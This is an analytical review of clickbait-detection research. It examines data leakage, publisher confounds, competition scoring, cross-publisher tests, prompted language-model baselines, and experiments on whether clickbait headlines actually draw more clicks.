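The results for vocabulary and n-grams may be flawed. The researchers compiled their phrase list from the whole clickbait collection, including headlines later used for testing. They also write that they estimated the naive Bayes model for subject words "using both datasets", but don't say whether they left out the test headlines each time. If they did not, the features contained some information about the right answers. Rebuilding every list and auxiliary model from the training headlines alone in each of the ten rounds would avoid this problem. Counts of words, punctuation and contractions don't have it, because a program can compute them from a single headline.

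More recent work supports the idea that such counts are enough to separate these headlines. In *ClickGuard*, Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) classified 32,000 headlines, largely from the same kinds of sites, using 18 counts and no n-grams or bait phrases. Five counts of length, question marks, exclamation marks and hashtags gave an accuracy of 72 percent. Thirteen counts of word types, such as pronouns, determiners and stop words, gave 88 percent, and adding the first five left accuracy at 88 percent.

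Chawla and colleagues also report that BERT reached only 63 percent without the counts, while their full model, which combined the two, reached 96.9 percent. The 63 percent is probably not a fair measure of what a language model can do, because they had frozen BERT's weights, and Nofar and colleagues' BERT model reached an F1 of 0.91 on its own clickbait task. The 96.9 percent may be somewhat optimistic, because Chawla and colleagues seem to have used the same 20 percent of the headlines for both validation and testing.

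### Features that help in one collection and hurt in another

Adding features does not always improve a classifier. Wiegmann, Völske and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Heuristic Feature Selection for Clickbait Detection*, using the Webis tweets to predict clickbait strength from 0 to 1. They began with 37,528 features, of which 37,332 were word or character n-grams that occurred more than twice. The rest were 184 word lists and 12 hand-designed measures, such as text length and sentiment. Their model was ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features while penalising large weights.

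To judge each feature, they removed features one at a time in random order, retrained the model after each removal and recorded how the error changed. They did this a million times, so each feature's usefulness was an average over about 26 combinations of other features. Then they kept the best-ranked features and tested subsets of different sizes.

Their error measure was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual strength. It was 0.0328 with all the features, 0.0297 with the best 12,008, and 0.0323 with just 375, still slightly better than the full set. On the competition's hidden test tweets, the selected model's error was 0.0351 and the winning neural network's was 0.0332. The square roots of these figures suggest typical errors of about 0.19 and 0.18 on the scale from 0 to 1, so a weighted sum of well-chosen counts came close to the best system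 of 2017.

The rankings support some of the 2016 features but not others. The number of stop words was again one of the most helpful measures. These tweets came from mainstream publishers and were labelled individually, so the measure's usefulness is not due entirely to the contrast between BuzzFeed and Wikinews. But average word length and starting with a number, both of which Chakraborty and colleagues used, made the predictions worse. Starting with a number may have failed because mainstream publishers begin tweets with death tolls and percentages as readily as with lists. The question mark helped when the program treated it as a separate word and hurt when it treated it as a character, so even the way a program splits up a text can affect whether a cue helps.

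### Combining style with embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network uses to represent a text. Texts used in similar ways get similar embeddings, so "heart attack" can be close to "cardiac arrest" even though the phrases share no words. In *Click It or Leave It*, Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues (2026) tested whether surface features still help a classifier that already uses embeddings. Because embeddings reflect meaning as well as wording, a detector that combines them with surface features is no longer purely stylistic.

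The paper describes 25 measures. Many resemble the 2016 ones: length, stop words, capitals, punctuation, numbers, pronouns and bait words. Others cover superlatives, speculative words such as "might", positive or negative sentiment, subjectivity, readability and variety of vocabulary. Some do not suit headlines. One measure of variety averages over 42-word samples, which are longer than nearly any headline. Another compares the headline with the article, so a detector given only headlines cannot use it. The final model uses 15 measures, but the paper does not list them.

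For data, Michaluk and colleagues combined two public headline collections with the Webis tweets and drew a sample of 20,000 clickbait and 20,000 non-clickbait texts. They trained on 80 percent and reserved 10 percent for the final test. The embeddings came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces up to 3,072 numbers per text. These are the main F1 scores:

| Input | Classifier | F1 |
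|---|---|---|
| 15 surface features | Random forest | 0.821 |
| Word and word-pair counts, weighted by rarity | Random forest | 0.829 |
| Embedding, 3,072 numbers | XGBoost | 0.864 |
| Embedding, 1,000 numbers, plus 15 surface features | XGBoost | 0.909 |

Fifteen style measures thus did nearly as well as a full count of words and word pairs, and adding them to the embedding raised F1 by 4.5 points. A follow-up paper, *ClickGuard* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026), which shares its title with Chawla and colleagues' paper, reports the combined model's decisions on 4,000 test headlines. The model flagged 1,785 of the 1,993 clickbait headlines and 150 of the 2,007 others, and these counts do give an F1 of 0.909. Judging by the accuracies, the embedding-only model made about 536 mistakes and the combined model about 358. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the choice of test headlines.

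The style measures may not have caused all of the improvement. The combined model also used a shorter embedding, and neither paper gives a score for that embedding alone. XGBoost might work better with 1,000 numbers than with 3,072, in which case the style measures contributed less. The follow-up claims that shortening the embedding "maintained" performance but gives no figures. Capitals and punctuation may also indicate which of the three collections a headline came from, and that alone would help the model if the collections have different shares of clickbait.

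The February preprint is also unfinished. It has a reference to "Table X", an empty conclusion section, and a promise of code with no link. The results for two word-embedding methods, Word2Vec and GloVe, are identical to three decimals on all five measures, which looks like a copying error. More seriously, the text taken from the Webis data is described in one passage as the tweet and in another as the title of the linked article. The Webis workers rated tweets, so if the model received article titles, some labels belonged to a different text.

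### The prompted language models

Michaluk and colleagues also asked two general language models to classify the headlines. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 0.71 with no examples in the prompt and 0.82 with a few. Google's Gemini-3 Flash scored 0.83 with one example and 0.84 with several. These results agree with earlier research, cited in *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026), in which prompted models did worse than models trained for the task.

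The comparison favours the trained classifiers, which could learn the labelling conventions of all three groups of labellers from 32,000 headlines in the same three collections. The language models had little information about those conventions because they were given only a one-sentence definition and at most a few examples. The prompt also required a single-digit answer with no explanation. GPT-4o-mini's F1 of 0.71 is lower than both its precision (0.76) and its recall (0.72), which is impossible for a single class, so the figures for the prompted models must be averages over both classes.

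Both are also small, inexpensive models, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024. So their scores can't show how well the strongest current models would do, particularly if they were given a full labelling guide and allowed to reason before answering.

### A weaker result from graph networks

Two members of the same team also worked on *Clickbait detection* (Kuntur, Ningrum and colleagues, 2026), which uses graph neural networks to classify headlines. Each headline's features are a 1,000-number embedding and two style scores, one for "baitness" and one for informativeness. The method links each headline to those with the most similar features, and the network then classifies it using its own features and those of its neighbours. GraphSAGE, one type of graph network, had an F1 of 0.857, compared with 0.847 for XGBoost and 0.838 for another type of graph network.

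These results are weak evidence for using graphs. All three scores are below the 0.864 that Michaluk and colleagues got from embeddings with no style features, using the same three sources. Kuntur and colleagues claim the style scores improved on embeddings alone, but publish no embedding-only result. They also refer to six style measures in one place and two in another, and give 98 milliseconds as both the time per headline and the time over 50 rounds of training.

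The XGBoost result helps a little with the missing comparison. If shortening the embedding were enough to improve XGBoost, this model should have improved too, and it did not. The 15 separate features are therefore more likely to be responsible for the 0.909, although the two papers may have shortened their embeddings in different ways.

Kuntur and colleagues also report that computing the embeddings for 40,000 headlines took 12,863 seconds, about a third of a second each. One of the main reasons to use surface counts is still that they need no neural network.

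### Calculating a baitness score by hand

Michaluk and colleagues combine several of their measures into one baitness score between 0 and 1, meant to show readers why a headline looks like bait:

Baitness = (EyeCatch + Curiosity + Sentiment + EaseOfText) / 4

EyeCatch = (bait punctuation + 3 × share of capitals + numbers) / 3

Curiosity = √((second-person pronouns + 2 × superlatives + speculative words + bait words) / 4)

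The formula caps both EyeCatch and the fraction under the root in Curiosity at 1. Sentiment is the square root of the strength of the positive or negative tone times the subjectivity. EaseOfText averages a standard readability score with a measure based on the share of stop words.

Kuntur and colleagues give two headlines as examples of high and low baitness, which can be used to work through the first two parts. The calculation needs a few assumptions. Capitals are measured as a fraction of all characters, including spaces. (The paper calls this a percentage, but on a scale of 0 to 100 almost every headline would reach the cap.) The exclamation mark counts as bait punctuation, the percent sign and the apostrophe do not, and "23%" counts as one number. The list of bait words is unpublished apart from a few examples, so the last assumption is that "You Won't Believe" is one entry.

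| | "You Won't Believe What This Celebrity Did!" | "Study Finds 23% Increase in Solar Adoption Across Europe" |
|---|---|---|
| Bait punctuation | 1 | 0 |
| Capitals / characters | 7 / 42 = 0.167 | 7 / 56 = 0.125 |
| Numbers | 0 | 1 |
| **EyeCatch** | (1 + 0.5 + 0) / 3 = 0.50 | (0 + 0.375 + 1) / 3 = 0.46 |
| Second-person pronouns | 1 | 0 |
| Superlatives | 0 | 0 |
| Speculative words | 0 | 0 |
| Bait words | 1 | 0 |
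| **Curiosity** | √(2 / 4) = 0.71 | 0 |

The EyeCatch values are almost the same because the formula weights "23%" as heavily as an exclamation mark, even though the number is the most informative part of the solar headline. Only Curiosity clearly separates the two headlines. Without the assumption about "You Won't Believe", the celebrity headline would still get √(1/4) = 0.50 for the word "You".

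Kuntur and colleagues give the celebrity headline a baitness of 0.82. The February formula cannot produce that score from the counts above. Even if Sentiment and EaseOfText were at their maximum of 1, the total would be (0.50 + 0.71 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.80. Either their version of the score is different, or the headline matches more than one entry in the bait list.

Suppose an editor changes the headline to "Fans react to what this celebrity did". The new headline has 37 characters and one capital, so EyeCatch falls from 0.50 to 0.03. The second-person pronoun and the bait phrase are gone, so Curiosity falls from 0.71 to 0. Both versions have seven words and eleven syllables, so the readability score is unchanged, and neither has an obviously positive or negative word. Baitness drops by about 0.3, although readers still don't learn who the celebrity is or what they did.

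The headline about voting for Obama gets a low score even unedited. Eight of its 40 characters are capitals, so its EyeCatch is 0.20, and putting "THIS" in lower case would halve that. The formula does not count the demonstrative that creates the curiosity gap, so the headline's Curiosity is 0 unless the bait list includes "this is why".

The combined classifier might still catch both headlines, since it also uses the embedding, and "what this celebrity did" may well resemble the clickbait in its training data. Michaluk and colleagues do not report a test on headlines rewritten to sound sober.

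## Testing the classifier on data it was not built from

Before the Clickbait Challenge 2017, researchers had reported F1 scores of around 0.75 on some datasets and around 0.95 on others, according to Potthast and Hagen. Chakraborty and colleagues' 2016 classifier is in the higher group. The competition tested 13 new detectors on the same hidden tweets, and the best had an F1 of 0.683. It was a neural network, a more powerful type of model than the 2016 classifier, so its lower score is probably due to the data.

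### How the competition scored its entries

A hundred teams registered, but only 13 submitted working software. The organisers ranked the entries by mean squared error, comparing each tweet's predicted score with the average of the five workers' ratings. Because the errors are squared, a miss of 0.6 counts nine times as much as a miss of 0.2.

A program that gave every tweet the average of all the true scores had an error of 0.0735. The winner's error was 0.033, 45 percent of that. Five of the 13 entries did worse than this program. Six beat the organisers' baseline, a weighted sum of features they had designed in 2016.

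The teams named their entries after fish. These are the official results for four of them and the baseline:

| Program | Squared error | F1 | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zingel (winner) | 0.033 | 0.683 | 0.719 | 0.650 | 0.856 |
| Organisers' baseline | 0.044 | 0.552 | 0.758 | 0.434 | 0.832 |
| torpedo | 0.079 | 0.650 | 0.530 | 0.841 | 0.785 |
| houndshark | 0.099 | 0.023 | 0.779 | 0.012 | 0.764 |
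| snapper | 0.252 | 0.434 | 0.287 | 0.893 | 0.446 |

Torpedo had the fourth-best F1 but a larger squared error than the constant score. The team's paper, *Clickbait detection using word embeddings* (2017), gives two more official measures, an explained variance of 0.35 and an R² of −0.08. Both compare the size of the errors with how much the true scores vary, but only R² gets worse when every score is off by the same amount. The difference between the two implies that torpedo's scores were, on average, about 0.18 too high or too low. They were probably too high, since the program caught 84 percent of the clickbait but nearly half of its flags were wrong.

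Houndshark's accuracy comes so close to the winner's because most of the hidden posts were not clickbait. *Multimodal Clickbait Detection by De-confounding Biases Using Causal Representation Inference* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives a total of 9,276 clickbait posts in the full corpus, and the torpedo team counted 4,761 in the training half. That leaves 4,515 among the 18,979 hidden posts, or about 24 percent. A classifier that never flagged anything would therefore have an accuracy of 0.762, almost the same as houndshark's. The winner found roughly 2,900 of the clickbait posts, missed about 1,600 and wrongly flagged about 1,150 other posts.

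### How a classifier can learn the publisher

A dataset has a source confound when each class comes from different publishers, so a model can learn to recognise the publisher instead of the trait. Chakraborty and colleagues' dataset of 15,000 headlines has this flaw, because all the non-clickbait came from Wikinews and all the clickbait came from BuzzFeed and four similar sites.

Training favours any feature that separates the two classes. Wikinews headlines are compressed and cover topics such as courts and earthquakes, while BuzzFeed headlines are full sentences about topics such as dogs and Disney. A classifier that uses these differences will get most of the labels right, whether or not it has learned anything about withheld information. Cross-validation cannot expose the problem because every test part contains headlines from the same sites, with the same differences.

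The shortcut fails when a new publisher combines the traits differently. In an invented example, a newspaper prints "Minister quits over secret letter: full contents revealed", which is terse and political but withholds what the letter said. A parenting site prints "Your child can start school in September if they turn four by the end of August", which is chatty, addresses the reader and withholds nothing. A classifier that had learned to tell BuzzFeed from Wikinews could easily get both wrong.

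A larger version of the collection, with 32,000 headlines, has since become popular. *Semi-Supervised Confidence Network aided Gated Attention based Recurrent Neural Network* (2018) lists the New York Times, the Guardian and The Hindu among the collection's sources. The extra newspapers make the quirks of Wikinews less useful to a classifier. But if they supply only non-clickbait headlines, as their reputations suggest, the two classes still have no publisher in common.

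Mordecki and colleagues argue that several influential studies got nearly perfect results because they used this kind of dataset. They make the same criticism of datasets collected from forums, because the topics and sources differ there too. Agrawal's dataset was collected from forums.

The problem can be extreme. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audited a fake-news dataset by giving a model each article's subject category but none of its text. The model classified every test article correctly because no category contained both real and fake articles. Clickbait datasets may not be that bad. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the 2016 classifier's accuracy came from recognising publishers, so the source confound is a likely explanation, but we don't know how much it explains.

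The Webis corpus, which the competition used, makes it harder for a classifier to identify clickbait by its publisher, because workers rated each tweet individually and the same publisher can appear in both classes. But *Clickbait Identification using Neural Networks* (Thomas, 2017) cites an earlier analysis in which the share of clickbait still ranged from 8 to 51 percent across publishers.

Suppose a collection has 100 posts from each of two publishers, one with the lowest share of clickbait and one with the highest. A program that flags every post from the second publisher catches 51 of the 59 clickbait posts and wrongly flags 49 others. Its F1 is 0.64, even though it ignores the text of the posts. The real corpus has 27 publishers, many presumably between these two, so knowing the publisher would help less there.

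### Other reasons for the gap

The two collections also differ in class balance, label quality and difficulty, so the gap between the classifier's scores on them does not measure only the effect of the source confound.

Class balance accounts for an estimated 0.05 to 0.07 of the 0.24 difference in F1 between Chakraborty and colleagues' classifier and the competition's winner. The winner flagged 65 percent of the clickbait and about 8 percent of the harmless posts, for an F1 of 0.68. If half the posts had been clickbait, the same rates would have given an F1 of 0.75. Chakraborty and colleagues' classifier flagged 90 percent of the clickbait and about 5 percent of the rest, for an F1 of 0.92. With the competition's share of clickbait, its F1 would have been 0.88.

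Label noise, which limits any detector's score on the Webis tweets, probably explains more. But consistent labels do not guarantee a high score. Agrawal's headlines had a kappa of 0.84, yet Potthast and Hagen put his F1 at around 0.75. (He had only 2,388 headlines, so a shortage of training data may have held his model back.)

The Webis posts are also harder to classify because many are mild cases, and the winning entry took only text as input, so it could not use the attached pictures.

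Experiments could separate these causes. To show the effect of the labelling method, Mechanical Turk workers could rate the BuzzFeed and Wikinews headlines under the Webis instructions. Scoring a detector only on Webis tweets with unanimous ratings would reduce the noise but also remove the mild cases. Only a test on new publishers would measure how much a classifier depends on the publishers in its training data.

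### A team whose own test was wrong

Snapper, the clickbait detector described in *A Two-Level Classification Approach for Detecting Clickbait Posts using Text-Based Features* (Papadopoulou, Zampoglou and colleagues, 2017), did much worse in the competition than its developers expected. It combined 65 classifiers, most of them using stylistic measures such as length, punctuation, readability and parts of speech. On 1,800 labelled posts that the developers had set aside for a final test, it had an F1 of 0.63, with precision of 0.91 and recall of 0.49. In the competition, F1 fell to 0.43 and precision to 0.28, while recall rose to 0.89.

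Assuming about a quarter of the posts in each test were clickbait, the program flagged too few posts in the first test (about 13 percent) and too many in the second (about 74 percent).

Papadopoulou and colleagues suggest three possible causes: an error in the submitted code, a large difference between the training data and the hidden data, or overfitting (learning quirks of the training data). A difference in the data is unlikely to explain such a large change, because the organisers took the hidden tweets and nearly all of the training tweets from the same sample. Overfitting should also have lowered the score on the 1,800 posts, since the team had kept them out of training. The most likely cause is therefore an error in the code, such as a feature that the program calculated differently on the competition's platform, but nobody has confirmed this. The team had also retrained the system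 before submitting it, so the program they entered differed slightly from the one they tested.

Builders can catch this kind of failure without new labels. If a detector flags 13 percent of posts in the laboratory and 74 percent after installation, either the software is faulty or the new posts differ from the old ones. Running the same few hundred posts through both the laboratory and installed versions would show which.

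### Tests on new publishers

Few studies seem to train a clickbait classifier on one collection and test it on another, so there is no reliable figure for how far performance drops. The nearest substitute is a test on new publishers from the same collection.

In *A Novel Contrastive Learning Method for Clickbait Detection on RoCliCo*, Broscoțeanu and Ionescu (2023) trained their models on articles from three Romanian news sites and tested them on articles from three others. They argue that a model could otherwise score well by recognising an author's style or a site's usual subjects. Three people labelled each of the 8,313 articles, and the share of clickbait ranged from 17 to 71 percent by site.

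Two classifiers using hand-designed features, such as question words, punctuation, readability and parts of speech, had F1 scores of 0.72 and 0.77. About 29 percent of the test articles were clickbait, so flagging every article would have scored 0.45. Surface features can therefore work on unfamiliar publishers, although these classifiers missed 38 and 30 percent of the clickbait. A Romanian version of BERT that used both headline and article scored 0.82. The best result, 0.885, came from another BERT-based model that learned to measure how closely each headline matched its article.

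Broscoțeanu and Ionescu do not report how the same models performed on new articles from the three training sites, so we can't tell from their results how much the change of publisher reduced performance. Three test sites are also a small sample of publishers, however many articles they supply.

In *BaitRadar*, Gamage, Labib and colleagues (2025) tested a clickbait classifier for YouTube videos, using data from around 2020. They labelled whole channels as clickbait or not, then combined six models that used a video's title, thumbnail, comments, tags, transcript and viewing statistics. Accuracy was about 98 percent on the main test set and 94 percent on 100 videos from channels outside the dataset.

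With only 100 videos, the true accuracy could plausibly be between 88 and 97 percent, so the drop may not be as small as it looks. The paper also does not report who labelled the videos or how many were clickbait.

Some of BaitRadar's inputs may have identified the channel. In the main test, the model that used only tags was 98.7 percent accurate, compared with 87.3 percent for the one that used only titles. Gamage and colleagues suggest this is because clickbait videos have more tags. Another possibility is that channels reuse the same tags across videos.

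To check whether the training had introduced bias, the researchers tested the system on 20 harmless videos by PewDiePie, whose channel the dataset labels as clickbait. The system classified more than 90 percent of them as harmless, so it evidently did not flag everything from that channel. But 20 videos from one channel are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that the training introduced no bias.

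The carpetshark team, which came third in the 2017 competition, added its own data to the official training tweets, but the results did not improve. The extra examples may have been too different from the Webis tweets, or their labels may have followed a different idea of clickbait.

### Croatian headlines from 2000 to 2024

Researchers can draw headlines from many publishers and years without testing a classifier on new ones. Anđelić and colleagues sampled headlines from 25 years of Croatian news. After labelling and cleaning, they had 2,907 headlines from about 30 outlets, 53 percent of them clickbait. They used 80 percent of the headlines for training, 10 percent for tuning and 10 percent for testing, but did not reserve whole outlets or periods for the test. They found no clear change in the share of clickbait over the years, but they report accuracy only for the test set as a whole,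 not by outlet or year.

Their main comparison is between models trained on the Croatian headlines and general language models that received only a prompt:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERTić, a South Slavic language model, trained on the headlines | 0.78 |
| Mistral 7B, best prompt | 0.73 |
| Multilingual BERT, trained on the headlines | 0.71 |
| Gemma 7B, best prompt | 0.71 |
| GPT-4.1, best prompt | 0.68 |
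| Logistic regression on weighted word counts | 0.67 |

These F1 scores are less impressive when compared with simply flagging every headline as clickbait. The larger class made up 55 percent of the test headlines. If that class was clickbait, as in the full dataset, flagging them all would give a precision of 0.55, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.71. Mistral's best result is barely above that, and GPT-4.1's is below it. BERTić's accuracy of 0.78 is clearer evidence that it learned something, because flagging everything would give an accuracy of only 0.55.

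GPT-4.1's F1 also varied widely with the prompt, from 0.30 to 0.68 across 16 prompts, half in English and half in Croatian. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the other prompted models were small by that year's standards, so the comparison is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

The prompted models flagged "Sensation: Niko Kovač new Bayern coach" and "Iraq: Five American soldiers killed in 24 hours", which the labellers did not consider clickbait. They missed "He didn't need an editor. He knew everything about writing", which sounds calm but leaves out who "he" is. More generally, Anđelić and colleagues found that the false alarms mostly had dramatic wording, capitals, numbers or exclamation marks, while the missed clickbait had a neutral tone but lacked essential context.

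Some of the English cues recur in Croatian. Pronouns were 1.9 times as frequent in clickbait as in other headlines and determiners 2.3 times as frequent, while proper nouns were 1.5 times as frequent in the other headlines. These cues are therefore unlikely to be specific to BuzzFeed and Wikinews. But a cue can indicate the same class in two languages and still need a different weight in each, so Chakraborty and colleagues were wrong to conclude in 2016 that their classifier could easily be extended to other languages because its features are common to many of them.

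### Designing a better test

The test should match the conditions in which the detector will run. Michaluk and colleagues designed their detector for a browser extension, whose users can open any news site, so it will often process text from publishers that were not in its training data.

To test the classifier on unfamiliar publishers, the builder can keep all of a publisher's posts out of training. With 27 publishers, one way is to form nine groups of three, train on eight groups, test on the ninth, and repeat until every group has been tested. The worst group's result is worth reporting alongside the average, because a classifier can work well on most publishers and badly on one.

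The builder can train a second model on the same number of posts, including some from the test publishers, and run both models on the same test posts. The difference in performance estimates how much the detector benefits from training on posts from the same publishers.

A builder can also hold out a time period. The Webis tweets run from December 2016 to April 2017, so a builder could train on the first four months and test on the last. A random split puts tweets about the same events in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier than real use. For a detector meant to work across languages, the builder can hold out one language at a time, provided the features exist in all of them.

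Duplicates need to be removed before the data is split into training and test sets. In the fake-news dataset from *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, 19 percent of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training data. Removing duplicates lowered the score by 0.70 points, and removing tags that named the source lowered it by 0.49. On what appears to be the cleaned data, the best classifier still got 7,698 of 7,766 articles right. Cleaning is worthwhile, but the classifier still needs to be tested on new sources.

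Exact matching also misses some repeats. Mordecki and colleagues note that newspapers often tweet the same article several times with different wording, so all posts that link to one article belong together in either the training set or the test set.

If a random split is unavoidable, a baseline model whose only input is the publisher's name shows how well the publisher alone predicts the labels. If this baseline scores almost as high as the real classifier, the classifier's score is poor evidence that it has learned to recognise clickbait.

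A second useful baseline is a simple model based on word counts. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) found that such a model reached 87 percent accuracy on one misinformation dataset, which equalled or beat the reported results of BERT. When a simple model does this well, its most heavily weighted words may reveal a shortcut, such as one site's catchphrase.

*Yesterday's News* (2024) describes a misinformation benchmark that masks or deletes text that could identify an article's publisher, to try to stop models from using the publisher as a shortcut. The paper reports that a model then had difficulty working out the publisher from the remaining text, and that training on a more diverse set of publishers helped models generalise. Masking works better for names and slogans than for habits such as using full sentences or contractions, because a stylistic classifier needs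 those habits as input.

The labels in a different collection may also follow a different definition of clickbait. The sensational but complete headline about Leticia Brédice is not clickbait under Mordecki and colleagues' rule, but labellers who count exaggeration might label it as clickbait. A detector's score could then fall even if the style of the texts were the same. Relabelling a few hundred of the new texts under the original definition would show how much of the drop comes from the labels.

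Researchers turn the same Webis ratings into classes by different rules, so their F1 scores are not strictly comparable. The competition's organisers used the most common rating, *Semi-Supervised Confidence Network aided Gated Attention based Recurrent Neural Network* requires a mean of at least 0.5, and Michaluk and colleagues require a median of at least 0.5.

### What recent scores measure

Michaluk and colleagues combined embeddings with style features and reached an F1 of 0.909, but their test meets few of these conditions. They pooled three collections and split them at random within each class. They removed duplicates and left out a file that overlapped with another collection, but did not reserve any publishers or periods for the test.

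Besides the Webis data, the pool contains two collections from the data-sharing site Kaggle. One is the set of 32,000 headlines, half of them clickbait, in which the clickbait and non-clickbait probably come from different publishers. About a quarter of the Webis posts are clickbait. In a balanced sample drawn only from the Webis posts and these headlines, the headlines would supply about 63 percent of the clickbait but only 35 percent of the non-clickbait. A program given only the collection each text came from could then classify 64 percent of the sample correctly. The 0.909 therefore measures performance on familiar sources, and some of it may come from recognising them.

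Training the same model on the Kaggle headlines and testing it on the Webis tweets would be more informative. The reverse would be too easy, because any model that can tell chatty prose from news style should do well on BuzzFeed and Wikinews.

Michaluk and colleagues tested one detector trained by others, a publicly available model based on the language model RoBERTa, and it had an F1 of 0.842. This counts as a test on new data only if the detector was not trained on the same public collections, which the paper does not establish.

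Chawla and colleagues claim superior generalisation across diverse editorial sources for their ClickGuard model, which reached accuracies of 96.9, 94.4 and 92.1 percent on three datasets. But they split each dataset into training and test portions, so each figure measures accuracy on text from the same dataset as the training data.

Their descriptions of the datasets raise further doubts. They count 71 percent of their Webis posts as clickbait, while other researchers count about 24 percent. They call the third dataset "Clickbait Challenge 2017", but its 2,388 headlines match the size of Agrawal's 2016 collection, not that of the competition's dataset.

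Mordecki and colleagues also tested their classifier on familiar publishers, deliberately keeping the same mix of 18 outlets in the training and test sets. They labelled every tweet individually, which avoids the worst of the source confound, but the F1 of 0.84 is still for those outlets.

Yu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.935 on the Webis corpus, far above the competition's 0.683. Their model uses pictures and linked articles as well as text, and they designed it to ignore misleading correlations. However, they used their own test split, and their inputs include the posting account's name, age and number of followers. Because the corpus has only 27 publishers, the model could use these details to identify the publisher and predict clickbait from how often that publisher posts it.

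Knowing the publisher can't explain the whole improvement, because it would not help a model predict the noise in the labels. A score this high is a reason to check for posts that appear in both the training and test sets, and to run the model on the competition's hidden tweets.

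## Checking whether the detected style changes what readers do

A detector that does well on unfamiliar publishers can reproduce people's labels, but the labelled style may still have no effect on readers. Accuracy only compares the detector's output with those labels, so it can't establish validity, which is whether a score measures what its users want to know.

Suppose a platform wants fewer people to click on articles that disappoint them, so it demotes every headline flagged by a detector that agrees with labellers on 95 percent of headlines. If readers click flagged headlines no more often than plain ones, the demotions change the style of the headlines readers see but do little to reduce disappointing clicks. The platform could not learn this from the labels. The Webis workers, for example, rated how strongly a tweet seemed to bait clicks, not whether they would click on it.

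*How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) distinguishes clickbait style from text optimised for clicks. A sober New York Times headline can be very effective, and clickbait style may just annoy some readers.

### What 12,448 headline tests found

Upworthy tested headlines by showing randomly chosen visitors different headlines for the same story and counting the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed tests the site ran between January 2013 and April 2015. After dropping tests with only one headline, they had 12,448 tests of 53,699 headlines, with about 205 million views and 2.8 million clicks.

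They counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary. They used a regression to compare headlines for the same story, adjusting for length, reading difficulty and date. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1.0 percent. These are relative changes. The average click rate was 1.39 percent, so a negative word would raise it to about 1.42 percent, or three more clicks per 10,000 views.

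No single Upworthy test could reliably detect a 2.3 percent difference in clicks. According to *LOLA* (2024), each version in a test had an average of 3,569 views and 54 clicks, and chance alone would typically move 54 clicks up or down by about 7, or 14 percent. A test of two headlines would need roughly two million views of each to detect the difference reliably.

The headline as a whole can affect clicks much more than one word does. For a story about a girl and some cartoons, a headline ending "But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10 percent. Another, with the phrase "Something Incredibly Troubling About The World We Live In", had a rate of 0.66 percent, though some of the gap may be chance. Both headlines contain one negative word and leave out what the girl said, so a detector could easily give them similar scores.

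Words related to sadness raised the click rate, words related to joy or fear lowered it, and words related to anger had no clear effect. A feature that counts all emotional words together would therefore mix opposite effects. The result for anger is not good evidence that rage bait fails, because an exploratory analysis linked some combinations of emotions, such as outrage, to more clicks. Moral language lowered the click rate.

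Robertson and colleagues describe the effect of negative words as causal, but Upworthy randomised whole headlines rather than single words. An editor who adds "heartbreaking" will often change other words too, so although the experiment can show that one headline attracted more clicks than another, attributing the difference to a particular word depends on the regression.

The tests also mostly compared Upworthy headlines with each other, so they can show which kind of bait worked better on that site, but not whether bait works better than plain news style.

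### Bait compared with plain headlines

In *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?*, Molina, Sundar and colleagues (2021) compared headlines with and without clickbait features in two experiments. In the first, 149 Mechanical Turk workers each saw eight headlines and could press "read more", "share", both or neither. Seven headlines each had one typical clickbait feature, such as a list, a question or a superlative, and the eighth had none.

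The plain headlines got the most clicks on "read more", with 84, compared with 77 for lists and 55 for headlines with modal verbs such as "should". The difference was statistically significant for four of the seven kinds of clickbait, but not for lists, demonstratives or "wh" words such as "why". Workers also rated the plain headlines highest for curiosity.

But the headlines were about different subjects, and there were only two of each kind for political news and two of each kind for other news. Some of the plain headlines were also not very plain, such as "Associated Press Reveals Secret Deal Allowing Iran To Expand Nuke Program!"

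The second experiment kept the subject the same. A former journalist wrote eight versions of the Iran headline, seven with one clickbait feature each and one with none, and each of 249 people saw one version. The researchers found no significant differences in clicks, shares, curiosity or perceived credibility.

This is weak evidence that style makes no difference. Only about 31 people saw each headline. If half of them would normally click, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 35 percentage points or more. All eight versions also contained the word "secret", so even the plain one contained an enticing word. Molina and colleagues advise news organisations to avoid clickbait because it is ineffective and damages their credibility, but neither experiment could rule out an effect large enough to matter to a publisher.

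### Four detectors, 371 headlines

In a third study, Molina and colleagues ran 371 headlines through four clickbait detectors with reported accuracies of 93, 93, 90 and 96 percent. Two were trained on human labels and two on labels based on the publisher's reputation. All four classified only 175 of the headlines, or 47 percent, the same way.

The reported accuracies can't all hold for these headlines. If they did, the four detectors' error rates would be 7, 7, 10 and 4 percent. Together, the detectors would misclassify at most 28 percent of the headlines, so all four would agree on at least 72 percent.

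The detectors still had something in common. The published figures for each pair imply that they flagged 72, 74, 60 and 60 percent of the headlines. If they had done so independently, all four would have agreed on about 20 percent. The same figures make it possible to calculate kappa for each pair:

| Detectors | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network (human labels) and SVM (human labels) | 78% | 0.52 |
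| Neural network (publisher labels) and SVM (human labels) | 75% | 0.47 |
| Neural network (human labels) and neural network (publisher labels) | 70% | 0.34 |
| Neural network (human labels) and naive Bayes (publisher labels) | 74% | 0.33 |
| Neural network (publisher labels) and naive Bayes (publisher labels) | 64% | 0.21 |
| SVM (human labels) and naive Bayes (publisher labels) | 64% | 0.21 |

The two detectors trained on human labels agreed most. The two trained on publisher labels agreed little more than they would by chance, possibly because they had learned the habits of different publishers. Even the best pair's agreement of 0.52 may be inflated, since both detectors may have been trained on some of the same headlines.

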